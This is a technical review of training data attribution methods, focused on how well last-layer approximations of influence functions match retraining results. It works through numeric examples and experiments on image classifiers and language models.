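# How far last-layer approximations of training data attribution can be trusted

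## What attribution estimates and how retraining checks it

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a machine-learning model's training set contributed to a particular model behavior. For instance, someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice might use it to look for the training documents behind that advice. Researchers also use it to find mislabelled examples, select data for further training and work out what credit a data provider deserves. Attribution takes so much computation for large language models that many methods examine only part of the network, often just the last layer.

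Attribution methods try to predict, without retraining, how a model would have behaved if a given example had been left out of its training data. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, retrain the model from scratch and compare the two models. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that doing this for every example takes as many training runs as there are examples, which rules it out for large datasets.

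A neural network consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly, and training consists of many small steps against the gradient. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at some point in training. The query is the output or behaviour whose origin someone wants to trace. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the query's loss when someone removes one training example and retrains the model.

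### The influence function

The standard estimate of the leave-one-out effect comes from robust statistics. It needs only the trained model and its data:

influence = (query gradient)ᵀ × (inverse Hessian) × (training gradient)

The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pulled on the parameters. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing one example barely moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data hold them in place, but can move them a long way where the loss is flat. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse Hessian therefore estimates how the parameters would move if the example were removed. The query gradient converts that movement into a change in the query's loss. In this form, a positive score means that removing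 the example should raise the query's loss, so the example helped. Zhu and Cangelosi put a minus sign in front, which reverses the meaning of the sign.

A one-parameter model trained on the examples 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows the arithmetic. The loss on each example is half its squared distance from the parameter, so training sets the parameter to the mean, 3, and the curvature is 1. For a query of 5, the loss is 2. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for the example 6 and 3 − 5 = −2 for the query. Multiplying the gradients and dividing by the curvature gives 6. Dividing that by the four examples (a constant that does not affect rankings) gives 1.5 as the estimated rise in the query's loss from removing the 6. Retraining without the 6 moves the parameter to 2 and the loss to 4.5, a rise of 2.5. The estimate has the right sign but is too small. In this model, the relative error shrinks as the dataset grows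 and each example matters less.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain the formula's derivation in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*. The derivation calculates how the best parameters shift when an example's weight is reduced by a tiny amount, then extrapolates linearly to removing the example entirely. It assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition, and their Hessian may have no inverse. Practitioners therefore substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix with no negative curvature, and add damping, a small constant that keeps the inversion stable.

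Damping also suppresses the directions with the lowest curvature. Wang and colleagues found that these components are essential for good estimates, so the damping constant affects the quality of the estimates as well as numerical stability.

### What counts as the right answer

The most literal check measures leave-one-out effects directly, by retraining the model without one example at a time. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 small, a language model of 124 million parameters, on a training set cut down to 1,024 short sequences. They picked 50 sequences at random, then trained one model on the full set and one without each chosen sequence. Because training is partly random, they repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. For each of 487 queries, they compared the measured and estimated rankings of the 50 sequences. The average rank correlation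 was 0.40 for LoRIF, their own compressed influence function, and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier one from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024).

This is the quantity the influence function is meant to estimate, but it is hard to measure at a realistic scale because the effect of a single example is very noisy. Wang and colleagues warn that a stable figure may take an extremely large number of retrained models. Fifty sequences chosen at random from 1,024 will mostly be ordinary ones, while an auditor usually cares about the few with the largest effects.

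Removing many examples at once gives a steadier signal. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses that idea in the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the query. The attribution method predicts the output for a subset by summing its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, averaged over queries.

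Suppose there are six training examples, and a method gives them the scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 1, D = 0, E = −1 and F = −2. Five models, each trained on three of the examples, then assign these probabilities to the correct answer:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 8 | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
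| A, C, F | 4 | 2 | 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, E | 3 | 3 | 0.55 | 2 | 1 |
| B, D, F | 1 | 4 | 0.31 | 5 | 1 |
| D, E, F | −3 | 5 | 0.35 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for n items without ties is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

If the method mistakenly scores D at 50 instead of 0 and the other five scores stay the same, the sums become 58, 4, 3, 51 and 47, the squared rank differences add up to 20, and the correlation drops to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that one outlier can spoil the LDS even when the rest of the ranking is sound.

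Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a usable LDS, and the same models can be reused for every query and method. Li and colleagues trained 500 models, five on each of 100 random halves of WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. EK-FAC, a well-established approximation of the influence function, scored 0.39. A plain dot product of compressed gradients scored 0.06, and similarity between last-layer activations scored 0.01. Influence functions normally score far below 1. Wang and colleagues reached about 0.5 in many settings by inverting the curvature matrix more accurately.

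A good LDS shows that the scores are right on the whole for large random changes to the data. It does not show that the ten examples at the top of the list belong there. The LDS also assumes that the effects of examples add up, which fails if two near-duplicates can substitute for each other. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), a study of image generators, rejects the measure because of its "large number of issues" and tests methods by removal instead.

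A removal test removes the training examples that a method ranks highest or lowest, retrains the model, and measures the behaviour again. Li and colleagues ran one on all 232,585 training sequences of WikiText-103, for ten queries. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for the next word. Removing the 1% of sequences that LoRIF ranked highest raised the query's perplexity by 2.9, and removing the top 25% raised it by 13.1. Removing the bottom 25% lowered it by 4.2, even though the models retrained without those sequences also had fewer training steps.

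Deleting any large block of data changes a model, so such numbers are hard to interpret without a control. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) included one in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text standing in for hazardous biology, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens (words or word fragments) that attribution ranked as most influential. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

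This check is the most relevant one for auditing because it copies what an auditor would do with the list. If the behaviour fades much more than under random removal, the flagged group mattered, even if the formula that found it is questionable. The test provides little evidence about the order within the group or about influential examples that the method missed. A null result is ambiguous, because the list may be wrong or the remaining data may contain substitutes for the removed examples. Each query and each method also needs its own retrained models, so Li and colleagues' design, with two methods, ten queries, four sizes, two directions and three seeds, requires 480 runs.

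None of this is practical for a model that takes a great deal of compute to train even once. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced a check that needs less compute, the tail-patch. They gave the finished model one more training step on a highly ranked example and measured how much the probability of the query's text changed. They averaged this change over the top ten examples for each query. On GPT-2 small, where both measures are feasible, Li and colleagues found that tail-patch scores rise almost linearly with the LDS.

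The exception was similarity between activations, which fell furthest from the line. Li and colleagues suspect that this method does not select the examples that would produce the largest parameter updates. If so, the tail-patch is biased toward gradient methods, since it scores examples by the effect of a gradient step on them. It also measures the effect of training on an example once more at the end, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start.

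There is little direct evidence that the check agrees with full retraining. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) found that a variant of it agreed with full retraining, but tested this on only four generated sentences. The ranking of methods can also reverse between studies. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar, their gradient method, beat the keyword search BM25 on the tail-patch. In Berdoz and colleagues' test on Wikipedia text, BM25's top 20 examples shifted the likelihood of the query by 68%, TrackStar's by 10% and random examples by 9%. Berdoz and colleagues used far smaller models, counted shifts in either direction, and ran TrackStar without its query-specific correction, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other.

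Some benchmarks test whether a method retrieves documents known to state a fact, which is a different target from the counterfactual. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that contain the fact, but worse at finding passages that influenced the model.

### Why layers get dropped

A gradient has one entry for every parameter. At 32-bit precision, each entry takes four bytes, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient of a single training example takes up 28 GB, and the gradients of a million examples take up 28 petabytes. Using 16-bit precision halves the storage but still leaves gradients very large. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives a figure of 16 GB for one 16-bit gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model. The full Hessian of the 7-billion-parameter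 model is too large to store, since it has 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns and would take up nearly 200 exabytes at 32-bit precision.

Recomputing the gradients whenever a new query arrives avoids the storage. Choe and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much compute as one pass of training over the data, which often costs more than a million dollars for a pretraining corpus. In Li and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, EK-FAC took 20 hours to recompute gradients and score 487 queries. LoGRA, which used stored, compressed gradients, took three and a half minutes but had a lower LDS (0.31 against 0.39).

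One way to reduce storage is to compress the gradients. Heo and colleagues get each example down to less than 16 KB. The other way is to ignore most of the network. In a 7-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 activations per token, the final layer has about 131 million parameters, so its gradient takes up half a gigabyte, compared with 28 GB for the full gradient. Compression is meant to keep some information from every layer, whereas dropping layers discards their gradients entirely, on the assumption that the remaining layers would rank the training examples in much the same order as the full network would.

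Most methods that avoid repeated retraining belong to one of four families:

- Representation similarity ranks training examples by how close their hidden activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, are to the query's, and uses no gradients.
- Gradient tracing scores an example by the match between its gradient and the query's, at one checkpoint or, in the standard form called TracIn, summed over several.
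- Influence functions add the curvature, usually through K-FAC, which treats each layer separately as a product of two small matrices, or EK-FAC, which also corrects the scale of each direction.
- Unrolling differentiates through the training run itself, exactly or approximately, and so needs checkpoints from during training.

Unlike the other methods, datamodels fit their scores directly to the results of retraining on random subsets. Park and colleagues treat them as a kind of oracle, accurate but often impractical to compute, since a good fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models. Gradient tracing and influence functions can both use the last-layer shortcut, and representation similarity often relies on the last layer's activations already.

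## How a last-layer score is computed and what it leaves out

The last-layer shortcut began with image classifiers in which researchers trained only the last layer, so it left nothing out. It does leave something out for most language models, because training changes their earlier layers as well.

### Frozen features and representer points

Koh and Liang (2017) popularised influence functions in machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For one of their models, they took Inception v3, an existing image network, froze every layer except the top one, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. The frozen layers turn each photograph into a fixed list of numbers, its features, so the top layer is a logistic regression (a one-layer classifier) on those features. With a small penalty on large weights, a logistic regression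 meets the influence function's assumptions, because its loss has a single lowest point and training can reach it. And because the other layers are frozen, removing a photograph can change only the top layer.

Koh and Liang gave no correlation with retraining for the frozen Inception network. Their leave-one-out tests used other models. For a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, they removed, one at a time, the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely when plotted. For a support vector machine, another simple classifier, the correlation was 0.95 once they had smoothed a kink in its loss. It was 0.86 for a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not converged. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the tests covered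 only the images with the largest estimated effects, which are easiest to distinguish from noise, and because the convolutional network was retrained from its finished parameters rather than from scratch.

Before direct tests of frozen features, Koh and Liang tested the frozen network indirectly. They used influence functions to choose a change to one training photograph, too slight for the eye to notice, that would make the retrained top layer misclassify a chosen test photograph. This worked for 335 of the 591 test photographs that the model had originally classified correctly, so the estimates were at least good enough to guide changes to the top layer's predictions.

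Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, designed a method around the last layer alone. They added a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared last-layer weights, and trained until the gradient with respect to those weights was zero. At such a point, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the average pull of the n training examples. Solving for the weights gives a sum with one term per training example. Multiplying that sum by the query's features f gives the query's output, before the final step that turns outputs into probabilities:

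query output = sum over training examples i of αᵢ (fᵢ · f), where αᵢ = −errorᵢ / (2λn)

The error is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Each term in the sum is a representer value, and the training examples with the largest values are the representer points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, computing these values for every training image for one query took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for an influence function. The method also needed a one-off, seven-second refit of the last layer.

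Yeh and colleagues checked that the terms add up to the model's actual output, and the correlation was almost 1. The algebra guarantees this match for any network that meets the two conditions, so the check doesn't show what happens when someone removes an example. If the training set consists of two identical examples, each accounts for half of the output, but deleting one and retraining changes nothing because the average loss is the same.

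The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists as a drawback of representer points that they depend on the final layer, while influence functions can use the whole model. But when Yeh and colleagues compared the two methods on animal photographs, they trained only the last layer for the influence functions too, so both methods left out the same layers.

Neither piece of work justifies the shortcut for a model whose training updates every layer, but the shortcut spread to such models anyway. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) described it as the usual way to apply these methods to large networks, and noted that it was often implicit in the code and not stated.

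### Error similarity times feature similarity

The last layer of a classifier or language model is a matrix of weights W, with one row per class or token. Multiplying W by the feature vector h, the activations from the layer below, gives one number per token, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, which equals the logarithm of that total minus the correct token's logit. Differentiating the first part with respect to the logits gives p. Differentiating the second part gives y, a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the loss is therefore p − y, the model's error. Each logit is the dot product of one row of W with h, so by the chain rule:

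last-layer gradient = (p − y) hᵀ

This is a matrix in which each entry is the error on one token times the value of one feature. To compare a query with a training example (marked with primes), one multiplies their gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, which simplifies to:

last-layer score = [(p − y) · (p′ − y′)] × (h · h′)

The score is the similarity of the two errors times the similarity of the two feature vectors.

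In a small example, a model has two features and a vocabulary of three tokens. The query has probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and features (1, 2), and its correct token is the second, so its error is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). A training example with probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), features (2, 1) and the same correct token has error (0.1, −0.4, 0.3). The error similarity is 0.42 and the feature similarity is 4, so the score is their product, 1.68, and the example helps. If the training example's correct token were the first, its error would be (−0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and the score would be −4.32, so training on it would push the query toward the wrong token. Similarity between final activations would be the same in both cases because it uses only the feature vectors.

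An influence function puts the inverse Hessian between the two feature vectors. Koh and Liang tested what this adds with a logistic regression that classified 1s and 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the query's label seemed helpful, because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. In fact, many of these images were harmful. Many image networks also have features that are never negative, so a plain gradient product on their last layer can make the same error.

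A text has an error and a feature vector at every position, and its last-layer gradient is the sum over positions. The score for two texts therefore adds up the products for all pairs of positions. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds a current method, RISE, on this formula. RISE gets both the errors and the features by running the text through the model once, so it doesn't need backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients for the earlier layers. It also compresses the errors and features. At one setting, it stores 131,072 numbers per training example, about a thousandth as many as in the uncompressed last-layer gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model.

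In language models, the error similarity matches tokens by identity, so synonyms do not count as similar. For the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", a score built on these errors ranked "Cat food, blanket orders" above "Feline dozing on coverlet". RISE therefore adds a second score, which first multiplies the error by the output weights. This turns the error into a direction in feature space, where related words can lie close together, and it moved the paraphrase above the advertisement. The product is also the error signal that backpropagation would send to the layers below, so RISE uses slightly more information than the last layer's gradient contains.

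Ran and colleagues justify the focus on the last layer by the size of its gradient. In large models, it often holds about 30% of the total squared gradient, while each internal layer holds only a few percent. That leaves about 70% in the rest of the model, and size alone does not show whether including it would change the ranking. They tested RISE on finding planted examples and selecting training data, but did not retrain models without the examples it ranked highest.

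### The terms that a last-layer score drops

The full gradient is simply the gradients of all the layers placed end to end. A dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it splits into one term per layer:

full gradient product = first-layer term + second-layer term + … + last-layer term

*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) likewise treats influence as an aggregate over layers. For an ordinary weight layer, as for the last layer, the term is the similarity of two error signals times the similarity of the layer's two inputs. The error signals change from layer to layer because backpropagation multiplies them by the weights of the layers above. Dropping the earlier layers' terms does no harm if they are small, or if including them would not change the order of the training examples. A very small network shows how both conditions can fail.

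The network takes two numbers as input and has two hidden units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each unit copies one input. A ReLU function then replaces negative values with zero. The output is 0.1 times the first unit plus 3 times the second. The query is (1, 1), and the two training examples are A = (2, −1) and B = (−0.5, 1.5). The targets are set so that the error (output minus target) is 1 in all three cases.

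The hidden activations are (1, 1) for the query, (2, 0) for A and (0, 1.5) for B. Since the errors are all 1, the last-layer term is the dot product of the activations, which is 2 for A and 1.5 for B.

In the first layer, the gradient for an active hidden unit is the error times the unit's output weight times the input. An inactive unit has a gradient of zero. A activates only the first unit, whose output weight is 0.1, so its first-layer term is 0.1 × 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.01. B activates only the second unit, whose output weight is 3, so its term is 3 × 3 × (−0.5 + 1.5) = 9.

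| Training example | Last-layer term | First-layer term | Full gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| B | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 |

A ranks first on the last layer alone, but the full product for B is five times as large. B acts mainly by changing the weights of a hidden unit that strongly affects the output, and the last layer's gradient doesn't include those weights.

Taking actual training steps confirms this. With half the squared error as the loss, the query's loss starts at 0.5. If only the output weights can change, one step of size 0.01 on A lowers the loss to 0.480, and one on B lowers it to 0.485. If all the weights can change, the step on A still lowers it to 0.480, but the step on B lowers it to 0.401. The last-layer score ranks A above B, which is correct if the features are frozen but wrong if the whole network trains. The example is contrived, with output weights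 that differ by a factor of 30, so it doesn't show how often real networks behave like this.

### Curvature that links the layers

Last-layer scores based on influence functions have a second omission, because the inverse Hessian mixes the layers. *On Influence Functions, Classification Influence, Relative Influence, Memorization and Generalization* (Kounavis, Dia and Ramazanli, 2023) splits a network into a classifier at the end and a featurizer, which is everything before it. The Hessian then has blocks C and X in its top row and Xᵀ and F in its bottom row. C is the curvature within the classifier, and F is the curvature within the featurizer. X holds the cross terms, which describe how a change in one part alters the gradient in the other.

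A last-layer influence function inverts C on its own. The block of the full inverse that belongs to the classifier is different:

(C − X F⁻¹ Xᵀ)⁻¹

The expression in brackets is the Schur complement. Inverting C gives the movement of the last layer when all the other layers stay fixed. In real retraining, the other layers adjust too, which can cancel part of the rise in loss that would otherwise hold the last layer in place, and the subtracted term accounts for this. The two inverses are equal only if the cross terms are zero.

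Suppose the last layer and the earlier layer each have a single parameter, with C = 2, X = 1 and F = 1. Inverting C alone gives 0.5. The Schur complement is 2 − 1 = 1, and its inverse is 1, so the shortcut halves the last layer's response to its own gradient. The full inverse also has an entry of −1 that links the two parameters. Suppose a query has a gradient of 1 in the last layer and 0 in the earlier one. Two training examples also have a gradient of 1 in the last layer, but their gradients in the earlier layer are 1 and −1. The last-layer influence is 0.5 for both examples. The full influence is 1 − 1 = 0 for the first and 1 + 1 = 2 for the second. The examples' gradients in the earlier layer therefore change the full influence even though the query has no gradient there.

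Kounavis and colleagues prove that the classifier-only formula is a good approximation when the directions in which the loss is flattest, which dominate the inverse Hessian, lie almost entirely within the classifier's parameters. They also warn that the formula does not itself measure the effect of removing an example, because training fits the classifier and the featurizer together.

Many methods that cover the whole network also ignore cross-layer curvature. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, explain that EK-FAC and DataInf, another approximate influence function, give each layer a separate block of the Hessian, so influence splits into one term per layer, as the plain gradient product does. Comparing EK-FAC on the last layer with EK-FAC on all layers can therefore show the effect of dropping the other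 layers' terms, but not the effect of ignoring cross-layer curvature, an effect that researchers have measured in small networks.

### Three things called the last layer

In a language model, "last layer" can mean the output head, the final transformer block or the final activations. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which combines information from different positions in the text (attention) and then processes each position separately (the feed-forward part). The output head follows the last block and turns the final activations into logits. The table gives the sizes of all three in a model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 4,096 activations per position.

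| Meaning | What it contains | Size | What scoring requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output head | The matrix W from the derivation above | About 525 million weights | Errors and features from a forward pass |
| Final transformer block | Attention and feed-forward weights | About 200 million weights in a standard design | Backpropagation through the head and into the block |
| Final activations | The feature vector h, with no weights | 4,096 numbers per position | A forward pass only, unless the method also uses gradients |

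The formula (p − y) hᵀ applies to the output head. A score computed from the final block uses different weights, and an output-head score omits that block's term. The two scores can disagree about a training example, even though papers may call both last-layer scores.

Some activation-based methods still use gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) introduced RepT, which combines the activations at a chosen layer with the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, not the weights. RepT chooses the layer by how similarity varies across the network, and uses the last layer when there is no unique minimum. At the final activations, this gradient is the error multiplied by the output weights, which is the same quantity RISE uses in its second score.

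Some models, including GPT-2, use the same weight matrix in the output head and to convert input tokens into activations. The gradient of that matrix therefore has a second part, which comes from the input side and requires backpropagation through the whole network. The expression (p − y) hᵀ omits this part.

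## Image classifiers: retraining only the last layer

A last-layer score treats a network's features as fixed, so its accuracy depends on how much of a training example's effect comes from changing the earlier layers. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measured this for photographs by estimating the effects of training images twice, first by retraining whole networks thousands of times and then by retraining only the last layer.

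### Memorization and influence from 4,000 networks

Feldman and Zhang define memorization as the difference that an example's presence in the training set makes to the network's accuracy on that same example:

memorization = P(correct, if trained with the example) − P(correct, if trained without it)

The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image. Measuring it by removing one image at a time from a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images. They could then use the same set of networks for every image, comparing those trained with it to those trained without it.

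The main test of the last layer used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, and 4,000 copies of ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers. About 2,800 of the copies were trained with any given photograph and 1,200 without it. A photograph's memorization is the difference between the shares of these two groups that classify it correctly. If 98% of the copies trained with it did so, but only 40% of the others, its memorization would be 0.58.

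By this measure, 18,099 of the training photographs had memorization above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which training on such a photograph raised accuracy on a test photograph of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 pairs, and in most of them the two photographs looked alike. The pairs with the largest effects were usually near-duplicates or pictures from the same series.

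Feldman and Zhang found support for these pairs by retraining 100 times without any of the training photographs that appeared in them. Accuracy on the 888 test photographs in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 percentage points, and nearly all of that drop came from those 888 photographs.

### What changes when only the last layer retrains

For the shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet50 on all 50,000 photographs and recorded the features that reached its last layer. They then trained 4,000 new last layers on those features, each starting from random weights and using a random 70% of the photographs. This cut the training time per model from about four hours to 20 seconds.

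The number of photographs with memorization above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. A lack of capacity doesn't obviously explain this, since the last layer had more than 200,000 parameters. The accuracy figures suggest instead that it happened because the photographs left out had already shaped the features. Whole networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3% on the test set, compared with 75.9% for the network trained on everything. The new last layers reached 75.8%, so leaving out 30% of the photographs barely lowered their accuracy.

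Suppose a photograph of a bee is mislabeled "lamp". Training on the full dataset adjusts the earlier layers until the photograph's features resemble those of lamps. A new last layer trained without the photograph will still classify it as a lamp, because it has learned to recognize those features from the other lamps. The estimated memorization is close to zero, even though the network would not have given that answer if all its layers had been trained without the photograph. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens in the representation, before the last layer.

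Retraining only the last layer still produced 457 pairs with influence above 0.15, but these are not just a subset of the original 1,015. Feldman and Zhang saw no visual similarity in most of the 457, and the influence estimates differed widely from those for the whole networks. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because the original pairs also had to pass the memorization threshold, which almost no photograph did when only the last layer was retrained.

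This result is stronger evidence against last-layer attribution than a poor score for one formula would be. A last-layer influence function estimates the effect of retraining the last layer on fixed features. Feldman and Zhang did that retraining, so better curvature estimates would not remove the discrepancy. Their measure is coarse, though, because it records only whether the predicted class is correct, and removing a photograph can change the loss without changing the predicted class.

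Later work agrees that memorization is not concentrated in the last layer, but does not settle on a single alternative location. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that memorization often depends on around five neurons or channels, scattered across various layers that are generally not the final ones.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, forced a smaller network to memorize by adding 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Then, one layer at a time, they kept only the part of the weights along the directions to which the network's output was most sensitive. With about 45 directions left in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary photographs was close to its maximum, but the network classified fewer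 than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so this method could not separate the noise images from the photographs there. The experiment shows where memorized images can be separated from ordinary ones, which is not quite the same as where the network stores them.

### Image results on the LDS

Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks to make their estimates. In 2023, Park and colleagues compared methods that require less computation on image tasks, including their own, TRAK. TRAK approximates the network by a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients from all the layers, compressed by random projection to several thousand numbers. It applies an influence formula to that regression and averages the results over several networks.

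To compute the LDS, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the data. CIFAR-2 consists of the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is a much larger set with 1,000 classes. The number in brackets is how many trained networks each method used.

| Method | Layers scored | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn (gradient tracing) | All | 0.056 (100) | 0.056 (20) | 0.008 (1) |
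| Influence function | Last | not given | 0.037 (1) | 0.037 (20) |
| TRAK | All | 0.203 (5) | 0.271 (20) | 0.188 (100) |
| Datamodels | None (fitted to retraining results) | 0.162 (1,000) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.145 (30,000) |

Park and colleagues also tested representation similarity, measured as the dot product of last-layer features, negated when the labels differed. Like TracIn and the influence function, it did not meaningfully predict what retraining would do.

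The table alone doesn't show that using only the last layer caused the influence function's poor result, because the method also differed from TRAK in other ways. It was limited to that layer because its inversion algorithm diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. In a separate, more informative experiment, Park and colleagues kept TRAK's formula and its 100 networks but replaced the gradients from all layers with last-layer features. The LDS fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2 and from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10. They suspect that the gap would widen on more complex tasks, although two image datasets are weak evidence for a trend.

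TracIn's scores show that including every layer was not enough by itself. When Park and colleagues removed the matrix that stands in for the inverse Hessian in TRAK, its LDS on CIFAR-2 fell from 0.499 to 0.056. On that dataset, leaving out the curvature did more harm than leaving out the earlier layers.

More accurate methods have appeared since. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), an exact form of unrolling, covers every layer and needs no separate curvature estimate. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGIC predicts the effects of removing training data almost perfectly when every source of randomness in training is held fixed. This result can't be compared directly with TRAK's scores, because Park and colleagues averaged over five networks for each subset. MAGIC needs a separate pass through the training run for each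 query, and each pass takes roughly as much compute as training the model.

### Where the last layer did better

In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Some examples are much more exposed than others. In *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) tried to find the exposed ones from a single trained model.

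Dorseuil and colleagues take their reference measure from LiRA, an attack that trains many "shadow" models, some with a given example and some without, and compares the example's loss in the two groups. They trained 200 shadow models on random halves of the data and recorded how often the attack correctly guessed whether each example had been used in training. They then checked how well various scores recovered the examples with the highest success rates, averaging over 16 other models.

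Their own score is a last-layer influence function in which the query is the training example itself. For a linear regression with squared error, it comes to:

score = 2 × error² × leverage, where leverage = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x is the example's feature vector, and X contains those of all the training examples. Leverage is high when an example's features are unusual, because few other examples then help determine the model's output there. If the training set is four examples with a single feature, whose values are 1, 1, 1 and 3, then XᵀX is 12, and the leverage is 1/12 for each of the 1s and 9/12 for the 3. If one of the 1s has an error of 0.5 and the 3 has an error of 0.2, their scores are 0.042 and 0.06, so the 3 ranks as more exposed even though its loss is lower.

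The table gives recall for a small image network on CIFAR-10. Recall is the percentage of the most exposed examples that a score also placed in its own top group of the same size. The last-layer row shows the slightly better of two versions, the one that corrects for the example's own contribution to the curvature.

| Score | Top 0.1% | Top 1% | Top 5% | Rank correlation, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
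| Last-layer score | 15.3% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 0.814 |
| Training loss | 4.0% | 17.3% | 43.0% | 0.813 |
| Full-network influence | 0.0% | 14.9% | 41.5% | 0.821 |

The last-layer score took 30 seconds per model, and the full-network score took 2.2 hours. On a dataset of Californian house prices, top-1% recall was about 46% for the last-layer score and 25% for the full-network score. The last-layer score is better only for the most exposed examples, since the full-network score had a slightly higher correlation over the whole of CIFAR-10. Even among the most exposed 1% of CIFAR-10 examples, the last-layer score missed about three-quarters.

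The full-network score was also at a disadvantage. Dorseuil and colleagues had to set the damping to 10 before their algorithm would converge, which they acknowledge alters the estimates. Where the curvature is well below 10, this damping makes the inverse almost the same in every direction, so the score approaches the squared length of the gradient. That discards the low-curvature information that Wang and colleagues found essential. The experiment shows that a well-behaved last-layer estimate can beat a heavily damped full-network one, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers carry no useful information about exposure.

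### Why ranking exposed examples is easier than tracing

Dorseuil and colleagues' reference measure is the effect of each training example on its own loss, so their test needs one number per example. Tracing a prediction, by contrast, requires ranking the training examples separately for each query.

Leaving out layers does less damage when an example is its own query. Each layer's term in the plain gradient product is then the squared length of that layer's gradient, which can't be negative, so the missing terms can't cancel the last layer's. They also tend to rise with it, because the error signal in every layer starts from the same error at the output, and an example that the model fits badly will often have a large gradient throughout the network. The last layer is therefore a plausible substitute for the whole network, though it isn't guaranteed to rank examples in the right order. Between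 two different examples, a layer's term can have either sign, so an earlier layer's term can outweigh the last layer's and reverse the sign of the total.

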